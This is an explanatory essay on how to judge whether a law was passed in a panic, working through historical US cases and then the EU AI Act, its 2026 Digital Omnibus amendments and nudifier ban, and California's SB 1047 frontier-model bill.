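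Now suppose that 80% of panic laws and 60% of other laws are revised early, because legislatures constantly amend laws. Then 80 of the 100 panic laws and 180 of the 300 others are revised. The chance that a revised law is a panic law is 80 in 260, or 31%, barely higher than the 25% chance for any law in the group. Even if critics are right that panic laws usually get revised, early revision is very little evidence that a law was passed in a panic.

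How strongly a mark points to panic depends on the ratio between its rate in panic laws and its rate in other laws. In this example, haste is six times as common in panic laws as in others, while revision is only a third more common. The odds that a law is a panic law start at 1 to 3, and haste multiplies them by six to give 2 to 1, which is 67% again. The absence of a mark is informative in the same way. Only 10 of the 265 laws that were not hasty are panic laws, or about 4%, compared with 20 of the 140 that were not revised, or 14%.

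The probability that a hasty law is a panic law also depends on how common panic laws are. If only 5% of the legislature's laws were panic laws, a hasty law would have only a 24% chance of being one. People who disagree about how often legislatures panic can therefore reasonably disagree about the same hasty law.

The odds cannot simply be multiplied again for each new mark of panic, because one mark can make another more likely. Suppose thin evidence appears in 80% of panic laws and 20% of others, a ratio of four. Multiplying the odds by six for haste and by four for thin evidence gives 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. That figure is correct only if, among panic laws and among other laws alike, hasty laws are no more likely than the rest to have thin evidence. In practice they are more likely to, because a legislature that skips its hearings will collect less evidence whatever its reason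 for hurrying.

If 75 of the 90 hasty panic laws have thin evidence, and so do 33 of the 45 other hasty laws, then a law with both marks has a 75 in 108, or 69%, chance of being a panic law. (The overall rates can still be 80% and 20%, if thin evidence is rare among the slower laws that are not panic laws.) That is less than three percentage points higher than the chance based on haste alone. Haste also leads to loose drafting, which leads to overbreadth, which leads to amendments. All five marks may therefore result from one rushed month, in which case a critic who treats them as five separate pieces of evidence is counting the same thing several times.

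### Two panics that historians dispute

The calculation takes for granted that somebody can say which laws were panic laws. Historians disagree about that even for the famous ones.

In 1950 the criminologist Edwin Sutherland gave what became the standard explanation of the sexual psychopath laws. He argued that newspapers sensationalised a few terrible crimes, the public became frightened, and psychiatrists, who stood to gain influence, offered the remedy. The public was certainly alarmed. After a series of child murders in New York in 1937, the *New York Times* printed 143 articles on sex crimes in one year, and a thousand people attended one protest meeting.

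Sutherland also argued that the alarm was out of proportion to the danger. According to Lave, he reviewed the killings of women and girls that the *New York Times* reported in 1930, 1935 and 1940, and found that 17 of the 324 involved rape or suspected rape. From this he estimated that there were no more than a hundred such murders a year nationally. A popular magazine had claimed that at least tens of thousands of potential sex killers were at large.

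Sutherland's count refutes the magazine's claim, but it leaves open whether other sex crimes were rising. He dismissed many reports of rape by arguing that women often made them up, an argument that has aged badly. Complaints of sex offences to the New York police averaged 900 a year from 1929 to 1935, then rose to 1,252 in 1936 and 1,891 in 1937. Frightened people report more, which may explain some of the increase, but the 1936 rise came before the murders.

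The evidence that alarm led to legislation is weaker still. Galliher and Tyree (1985), in *Edwin Sutherland's research on the origins of sexual psychopath laws*, re-examined Sutherland's account and concluded that panic in the press explained less than he had claimed. The dates give their doubts some support, since Michigan passed the first of these laws in 1935, two years before the New York murders. Lave's breakdown of the states with such statutes doesn't include New York, where the alarm is best documented, although New York City's mayor devised his own scheme for keeping sex offenders in hospital.

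Other explanations rely less on panic. Many reformers thought it progressive and humane to treat offenders as patients. Denno (1998), in *Life Before the Modern Sex Offender Statutes*, points to changing gender roles and the rise of psychiatry, which had made the idea of a sexual psychopath easier to accept. Minnesota passed its 1939 law after a sex-crime panic, but Ladd-Taylor (2019), in *Ravished by Some Moron*, traces the law's origins to eugenics, the movement to stop supposedly unfit people from having children. The panic may explain when the law passed, while older ideas explain much of its content.

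Most magazine coverage of marihuana probably came too late to have caused the Marihuana Tax Act, which Congress passed in August 1937 and which in effect outlawed the drug across the United States. The sociologist Howard Becker counted only four magazine articles on marihuana in the two years to June 1937 and seventeen in the two years after that. This casts doubt on the popular story that Harry Anslinger, the head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, frightened the country with tales of murderous addicts until Congress gave in, though Becker himself held the bureau mainly responsible for the Act in *Outsiders* (1963).

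In *The Puzzle of the Social Origins of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* (1977), John Galliher and Allynn Walker found no sign of a national panic before the Act and concluded that Congress had treated it as minor, routine business. One exchange in the House of Representatives fits that view, since legislators frightened of marihuana would presumably have known what it was. When a colleague asked what the bill was about, the majority leader, Sam Rayburn, answered that it had to do with something called marihuana, which he believed was a narcotic of some kind.

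Musto (1972), in *The History of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, however, calls the law largely a response to political pressure, including from enforcement agencies. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Marihuana Legislation* describes a public that was largely unaware of the drug in the early 1930s, though this changed after 1935. A chronology from the Supreme Court of Ohio shows that Anslinger's bureau at first preferred to leave the matter to the states and urged them to adopt a uniform narcotics law. This looks more like lobbying by officials than mass fear, although the officials and local politicians may have been alarmed themselves.

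The five marks work badly for the Marihuana Tax Act. The Treasury sent its proposal to Congress on 14 April 1937, and the Act became law on 2 August, less than four months later. Congress did hold hearings, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937) records one as late as 12 July. But the evidence was thin. William Woodward of the American Medical Association complained to the House committee that officials had spent two years preparing the bill in secret and had brought no first-hand evidence of the harms they described. Even so, the Act survived until 1969, when the Supreme Court ruled against its central mechanism, and it may have involved no public panic at all.

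### Choosing laws because they failed

People remember the sexual psychopath laws and the Marihuana Tax Act because scholars came to think them bad. Most examples of panic laws enter the literature this way, which makes them poor evidence of how to recognize one. If critics pick laws for being too broad, largely symbolic and later revised, finding those traits in them doesn't show that the traits distinguish panic laws. Such a list also can't show how often alarm leads to a bad law. And because it leaves out ordinary laws, it can't show how often they have the same traits.

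A fairer method would be to list every disaster or scare over, say, thirty years before looking at what followed, and then record whether the legislature did nothing, passed a sound law or passed a poor one. Hunter and Brisbin partly did this by including places that had rejected breed bans, which weakened the support for their theory of panic.

Such a list would include the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Nobody had tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require anyone to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, and about eight months later President Roosevelt signed the Act, which made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

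The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act looks suspicious when judged by a checklist. Congress wrote the requirement for new drugs in the months after a shocking series of deaths, and applied it to every new drug, including the harmless ones. In 1939 Congress postponed some of the Act's labelling rules. Yet most people now regard the Act as one of the great successes of American regulation. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, used its powers from 1960 to keep thalidomide off the American market while the drug was causing severe birth defects in Europe.

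The drafting record shows that the 1938 drug law was fast but not panicked. In 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the old food and drug law, and Congress argued over versions of it for five years while medicine makers fought it. The clause added in 1938 was written quickly, but it addressed the failure that had killed people, and it was easy to see how it would have prevented those deaths.

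Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, takes a much less favorable view of the history of financial regulation. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano argues that Congress passes major financial laws almost only in a crisis, when it has little time and poor information. It adopts whatever proposals are already available, and the American system then makes the resulting laws very hard to repeal. Romano had earlier described the main rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, as "quack corporate governance". One of them, a ban on auditors selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, shows that an old proposal can be as poorly tested as a new one. The idea had been around for years, but Romano found that most of the existing studies did not show that it improved audits.

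Sarbanes-Oxley also shows that how fast a law seems to have passed depends on which event is counted as the trigger. President Bush signed it five weeks after WorldCom admitted its fraud, but nearly eight months after Enron went bankrupt, which is about as long as Congress took over the drug law. A critic who wants to show haste will count from WorldCom, although committees had already been holding hearings on Enron for months.

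Romano recommends making crisis laws expire or face review after a few years, and letting regulators waive rules that turn out badly. If Congress took that advice, revision within five years would be a sign of careful lawmaking, though it counts as a sign of panic on the checklist.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts much of Romano's description but draws the opposite lesson. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues that a crisis is often the only time when scattered investors can beat a well-organised industry. In quiet years the industry blocks reform, and once the public has lost interest it weakens whatever passed. On this account, waiting for calm lets the industry block the law, and early revision may show that a law was working. The food and drug bill, stuck for five years before the poisonings, fits Coffee's argument well. Romano seems right that crisis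 laws need a second look, but the 1938 Act is strong evidence against the view that they should not pass in the first place.

### When fear helps

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein give the best account of how alarm can grow without new evidence. People judge a danger likely if they can easily think of an example, so a vivid story makes some of them worry. Others who know little about the subject treat that worry as information and start to worry too, which persuades still more people. Those who doubt the danger keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or stupid. Almost everyone ends up believing in the danger, although hardly anyone has checked whether it is real. Campaigners who understand this process can use it to spread alarm by publicizing well-chosen cases.

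Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump. They argue that fear there was far greater than the evidence of illness justified, and that it helped produce the Superfund law of 1980, which pays for cleaning up toxic sites. But they also accept that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger officials have ignored.

One practical check is to trace the claims in a legislative debate back to their sources. If ten witnesses all rely on one estimate, the legislature has heard one piece of evidence. The sex-crime alarm involved some repetition of this kind. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote in 1947 that sex crime was rising faster than any other kind of crime. Two years later, as Lave notes, James Reinhardt and Edward Fisher cited Hoover when they wrote in a criminology journal that sex crimes were rising across the country.

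Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, dispute the idea that frightened governments decide badly. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) they argue that fear concentrates attention and gives officials a reason to deal with dangers they had been neglecting. People can be too complacent in normal times, so fear may make their judgement more accurate. Posner and Vermeule were writing about war and terrorism, where a government may have to act within days. Their argument is weaker for a permanent statute, because the statute remains after the fear has passed. But it does show that a critic has to prove both that legislators were afraid and that the fear led them to a worse choice than they would have made without it.

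Documents sometimes show that a measure was driven by panic. In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed the order that the army used to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast. Officials already had evidence against the policy. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had advised dealing with suspects individually, and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had told the attorney general that the demand for mass removal came mainly from public and political pressure and had little factual basis.

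## Was the EU AI Act rushed, too broad or short of evidence?

The EU AI Act took nearly 38 months to go from the European Commission's proposal to signing, about twice the usual time, so the law as a whole was not rushed. But its two main sets of rules have very different histories. The rules on uses of AI, which ban some applications and treat others as high-risk, followed three years of preparation, and most were drafted before ChatGPT existed. The rules on general-purpose AI models took their final shape in 2023, amid the alarm over ChatGPT. They had no impact assessment of their own, and negotiators reportedly set their compute threshold by choosing a midpoint between competing proposals.

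When the EU revised the Act in 2026, it delayed the rules on high-risk uses but left the rules on models almost unchanged. Yet the rules on models are the most plausible example of panic lawmaking in the Act.

### The preparation

In June 2018 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and campaign groups to advise it on AI. They published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. That July Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become the Commission's president, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. That seems too little time to draft a good law, but the Commission missed the deadline by more than a year. In February 2020 it published a White Paper that set out options and asked for comments, and it received more than 1,200 responses. By the Commission's count, 42% of respondents wanted a new legal framework and 3% thought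 existing law was enough, though people who answer Commission consultations are not a representative sample of the public. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

Officials also had to write an impact assessment, which compares a law's likely costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. The European Commission does not propose a law of this kind until its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel, has approved the assessment.

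The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the first draft of the impact assessment in December 2020. It asked why officials had chosen the four practices they wanted to ban, and told them to define and justify their list of high-risk systems. It also found that they had discarded some options without explanation and made too little use of the consultation. The officials resubmitted the assessment in February 2021, and the board passed it a month later but still complained that they had not justified their cost figures or given sources for them.

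A first rejection is not unusual. The Data Act, an EU law on access to data, also received one, according to Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a negative opinion* (2021). The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) approved the assessment for a planned Cloud and AI Development Act only at the third attempt. The rejection is therefore poor evidence that officials were unusually careless about AI. It does show that their work had to pass a review, which Kenneth Baker's dog bill did not.

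The officials estimated that complying would initially cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk application, plus €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs and €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. But they put no number on the benefits, and listed the reduction in risks to safety and rights as "not quantifiable". The law professor Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the finished Act relies too little on empirical evidence and does not weigh risks against benefits.

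That criticism is fair, but a harm can be well documented even if nobody can put a price on it. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. The evidence was much weaker for the proposed ban on "social scoring", in which a government rates citizens on their general behaviour, because European governments were hardly doing it. Like Baker's ban on the tosa, this was a precaution that required little change.

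### Thirty-eight months to a signature

The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, narrowing the definition of AI and exempting some minor uses in the high-risk areas. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted more bans, including on emotion recognition at work and on most predictive policing. The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August, just over 39 months after the proposal.

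The AI Act took 38 months from proposal to signature, the same period that the official averages measure. Laws agreed at first reading between 2019 and 2024 took 17 months on average, or 20 without the urgent files on matters such as the pandemic, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. The AI Act was also agreed at first reading, but took almost twice as long as the non-urgent average. It took about as long as the average law that went to a second reading, which was 39 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

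In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper for the free-trade think tank ECIPE, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue that part of the EU AI Act was rushed, even though the law was slow overall. They call ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" that greatly sped up a process that might otherwise have failed, and they accuse the EU of putting speed before precision.

The Act would probably have passed without ChatGPT. The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's text twelve days before OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and Parliament's committees had been working through thousands of amendments since the summer. ChatGPT may well have made the negotiators keener to finish before the European elections of June 2024, but legislators hurry before an election whether or not anyone is frightened.

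Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also describe a "minor hysteria" about generative AI during the election campaigns of spring 2024. Negotiators had settled the substance of the Act by then, so the alarm could only have helped to win support for it. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also give other reasons for the Act. The EU wanted one set of rules for its single market, and it needed binding law to restrain national governments, some of which might drift towards authoritarianism. They suspect that it also wanted to slow down foreign competitors, which would be discreditable but would be protectionism rather than panic.

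### What ChatGPT changed

The April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. It classified each AI system by its intended purpose, such as marking exams or sorting job applications, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Several people noticed this gap well before ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute was already pressing the EU to close it in 2021. In March 2022, the law professor Lilian Edwards listed four problems with the proposal in *Expert opinion* (Edwards, 2022), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She argued, among other things, that AI is not a finished product from one manufacturer, because one company may build a model that many others adapt.

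In November 2021, the Council's draft largely exempted general-purpose systems. In May 2022, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for them instead. In November 2022, member states' ambassadors approved a text that would apply some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that could be put to a high-risk use, and would leave the Commission to work out the details later.

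The idea of regulating general-purpose AI predates the alarm, but the Council was worried about the same harms that the rest of the Act addresses, such as a biased hiring tool built on someone else's model. The Council's text had no compute threshold and no category for models that might be dangerous simply because of how capable they are.

Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) write in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that ChatGPT's rapid spread caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act, including its two lead negotiators, replied with an open letter. They thought some of the institute's statements were alarmist but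 shared its core concern, and they promised rules specifically for very powerful AI.

Two months later Parliament voted for such rules. Companies that made "foundation models", large models that others can adapt, would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. These duties would apply whatever the model's size.

Even if panic influenced Parliament's plan in the spring of 2023, the industry and three of the largest member states had cut it down by the winter. In November France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Chun and colleagues note that President Macron lobbied openly on behalf of developers such as Mistral, a French AI company. The December compromise set two levels of obligation. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a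 copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with lighter rules for many open-source models. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### The number in the threshold

Chun and colleagues report that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations was a compromise between Parliament and the Commission, one of which had demanded 10^24 and the other 10^26. They say "reportedly" and rely partly on a podcast, so the account may be oversimplified. If it is right, the negotiators chose the number by bargaining rather than by finding out at what scale models become dangerous.

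Probably nobody could have found that out in 2023, though, so any threshold would have involved guesswork.

When the Act was negotiated, its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute probably covered only one or two models, including GPT-4. The negotiators also let companies argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and let the Commission designate a model below it as risky or change the threshold without a new law. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, so the power to change it matters.

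The lack of an impact assessment for the rules on general-purpose models is harder to defend. The scrutiny board's two opinions do not mention these models, because the proposal it reviewed had no rules for them. Under a 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council are supposed to assess their own substantial amendments when they judge it appropriate and necessary, but there is no sign that they did so here. The 2021 assessment, which did not cover these models, expected the EU to need five full-time staff, but in May 2024 the Commission announced that its new AI Office, which supervises the models among other tasks, would employ more than 140.

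Much of the deliberation took place after the law had passed. Between autumn 2024 and July 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how companies can meet the law's duties for AI models, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on it. This process made the rules better informed, but the participants could no longer question whether the duties should exist.

The rules on models therefore show two of the five marks fairly clearly. Negotiators agreed them about a year after ChatGPT appeared, skipped a step that the rest of the proposal had gone through, and had little evidence about where to draw the line. Alarm plainly influenced both the content and the timing. But the problem was real, critics had identified it before the alarm, and the final duties were narrower than those Parliament had voted for when alarm was at its height.

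### How much does the Act cover?

The 2021 proposal defined AI by listing techniques, including "statistical approaches", which could have covered software that few people would call AI. The final definition follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This is still broad, and the Commission had to issue guidelines in February 2025 to explain that the definition excludes simpler software, such as basic data processing.

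Most systems that meet the Act's wide definition of AI face few duties or none, so its breadth does less damage than it seems to. The serious obligations start with the high-risk list. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, assesses borrowers or helps a robot perform surgery. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, scientific research and purely personal use.

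Lee-Makiyama and Lozano overstate the Act's breadth when they object that it makes whole sectors high-risk by default, even where a system poses no substantial harm. A system in a listed area is exempt from the high-risk duties if it doesn't profile people and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already done, or does something similarly minor. The company decides whether its system is exempt, but must document that decision and register the system.

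The share of real systems that the list covers is a better measure of overbreadth. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, assessed 106 business systems under the draft law. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share is not far above the Commission's range, but the unclassified share is a bigger problem, because a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies to it may pay for compliance it does not need or abandon a harmless product.

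The EU has since admitted that the Act was too broad in places. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, legislators conceded that the Act's definition of a "safety component" risked making systems high-risk without justification. They clarified that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone. They also softened a duty on every company that provides or uses AI, which must now take measures to support its staff's understanding of the technology rather than ensure it. The faulty definition dates from the 2021 proposal, before ChatGPT was released.

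Other critics think the Act covers too little. Edwards objected that the proposal gave people assessed by AI systems almost no role and no right to complain. Legislators later added a right to complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation. Civil liberties groups dislike the exemption for national security and the exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in some cases. They also regard the clause that lets providers declare their own systems exempt from the high-risk list as a loophole, though it addresses much of ECIPE's complaint. *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter, finds "good reasons for skepticism" about the regulatory machinery the Act depends on.

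The Act can be too broad for a firm with a harmless product and too weak against a police force, so both criticisms can be true. But its gaps make panic a less likely explanation. Frightened legislators do not usually spend months writing exceptions, and many of these exceptions favour governments and companies that argued hard for them.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and amend parts of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* recounts. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Commission wanted to tie their start to the availability of technical standards and other support. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and reached a compromise in May 2026.

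Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The presidents of the two institutions signed Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

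| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as disclosing chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
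| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their makers change the design significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also gave governments another year to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision.

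The EU delayed only parts of the AI Act. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) says that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns companies that the transparency duties still apply from that day. The Omnibus also kept the 10^25 threshold and the duties attached to it, and it enlarged the AI Office's powers over systems built on general-purpose models.

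### Why did the EU delay its own rules?

Legislators began to retreat from the Act two years after it took effect, before its central duties had started, by postponing the high-risk duties. People who think the Act was a panic law can cite this, because early revision is one mark of such laws, though it is weak evidence at best. But the high-risk duties came from the calmer years before ChatGPT. If the EU had been undoing rules written in fear in 2023, it would have started with the rules on models.

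In the preamble, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, for example that a system must be suitably accurate, and leaves European standards bodies to turn them into specifications an engineer can check. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

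A legislature's account of its own motives deserves some suspicion, but this part is easy to check. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. The Commission also originally planned to tie the duties to the arrival of standards and other support, which makes sense only if their absence was a real problem. The delay still counts against the people who wrote the Act, because they fixed the start date before they knew how long the standards would take. Bad planning of this kind is common in technical regulation and can be explained without panic.

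Late standards do not fully explain the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, although the standards were already late. Four months later, after political pressure had grown, it proposed a delay. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy scholar Philip Haynes describes lobbying by large technology companies and German chancellor Friedrich Merz's complaint that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. He also notes that some civil society groups saw the Omnibus as a retreat from hard-won rights.

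Several of the changes have nothing to do with standards. The Omnibus extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, simplified the registration of systems that claim an exemption, and removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Concern about competitiveness explains these changes much better than late standards do. Late standards probably made some delay unavoidable, but business pressure determined when the Commission gave in and what else it conceded.

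In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems. The changes concede too little, in Raposo's view, because they are "more cosmetic than real" and only provide more time. If so, the EU has not repudiated its law. Apart from the narrower definitions and the concessions, companies will face much the same high-risk duties in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026.

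The Omnibus was more rushed than the Act it amended. It went from proposal to signature in under eight months, about a fifth of the time the Act took, and the Commission published a staff working document with it instead of a full impact assessment. People don't generally call it a panic law, because the August deadline was foreseeable. Laws that add duties should get the same allowance when they are rushed to meet a foreseeable deadline.

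### The ban on nudifier apps

The Omnibus also contains the EU's closest recent match to a quick ban following a shocking event. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, the chatbot on its social network X, a new image-editing tool. Within days people were using it to make realistic sexual pictures of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an estimate by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, that the tool produced at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January.

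The Commission's November proposal had contained no such ban. After the scandal, 57 members of the European Parliament pressed for one, and on 11 March 2026, about eleven weeks after the scandal began, the centre-right and centre-left in Parliament agreed to include it. The ban became law less than five months later. The first notorious "nudifier" app had appeared in 2019, and a 2024 directive already required member states to make it a crime to create and share such images. But it was the scandal that led legislators to add this ban to a bill about something else, without an impact assessment of the ban.

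The evidence of danger was strong. Unlike the risks from future models, these harms had already happened to identifiable people, and researchers could count the pictures. There was less evidence that the remedy would work, because determined users can run open-source image generators on their own computers, where no company can stop them.

The ban is surprisingly carefully drafted for one produced so quickly. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent, and separately covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system intended to make this material. They also may not sell a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the material. The preamble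 excludes cartoonish bodies, medical images and clothes-fitting apps that expose nothing, among other things. Companies may still argue about which safeguards are "reasonable", but the ban makes far more effort to exclude harmless cases than the Dangerous Dogs Act did.

The new ban is more than symbolic, although a Commission spokesperson had described Grok's output as "clearly illegal" before the ban existed. The earlier criminal laws were aimed mainly at people who make or share the pictures. The ban also reaches the companies that supply the tools, which can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It most resembles the clause on new drugs that the US Congress wrote after the sulfanilamide deaths, because both were written quickly after a scandal and address the failure that caused it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is too early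 to know how many nudifier apps it will drive off the market.

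## Was California's SB 1047 a panic bill, and what does its veto show?

SB 1047 was not a panic bill in the usual sense. No accident prompted it, and legislators worked on it for nearly seven months, sent it through six committees and amended it ten times. Its weak point was evidence, because supporters feared harm from models that did not exist yet and had many expert warnings but few measurements. Governor Gavin Newsom criticized the bill partly on that ground when he vetoed it, but the veto is weak evidence about whether fear drove the legislature.

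### What the bill required

The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also covered some fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data, but only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. As far as legislators knew, no existing model met the thresholds.

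The bill was aimed at "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious enough wrong to count as a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

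Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model: protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to explain how the company would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and the company would have to publish a redacted version. The developer would also have to test the model before releasing it, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and companies renting out very large computing clusters would have to find out who was using them to train such models.

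Enforcement fell mainly to the attorney general. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that only just qualified, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. The developer's central duty was to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so it was not automatically liable for whatever its model did.

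### What the amendments removed

The bill was harsher when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It centred on a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in a model. Developers who could not make that finding would have had to be able to shut the model down and to certify their compliance every year (DLA Piper, 2024). The table compares the final text with the March version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes in detail.

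| Subject | March 2024 | As passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, plus some fine-tuned models |
| Safety finding before training | Developers certified it under penalty of perjury | Removed |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Removed; a nine-member board would approve another agency's rules |
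| Shutdown | All copies and derivative models | Only those the developer controls |
| Deletion of a model | The attorney general could ask a court to order it | No longer listed |
| Largest fines | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | Removed |

Some amendments made the bill stricter. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains why the committee removed an exemption that would have let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by declaring their own models harmless. The committee also made outside audits mandatory.

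One late change looks like a drafting mistake. After June, legislators added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models, which spared small companies that adapt someone else's work. But they also put that minimum into the definition of a "covered model derivative", the term for altered copies that the bill still regulated. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to remove a model's safeguards. A court might have interpreted the bill in a way that closed the gap, but hurried drafting does produce mistakes like this.

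### Seven months in the legislature

The votes below come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which records every stage.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
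| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
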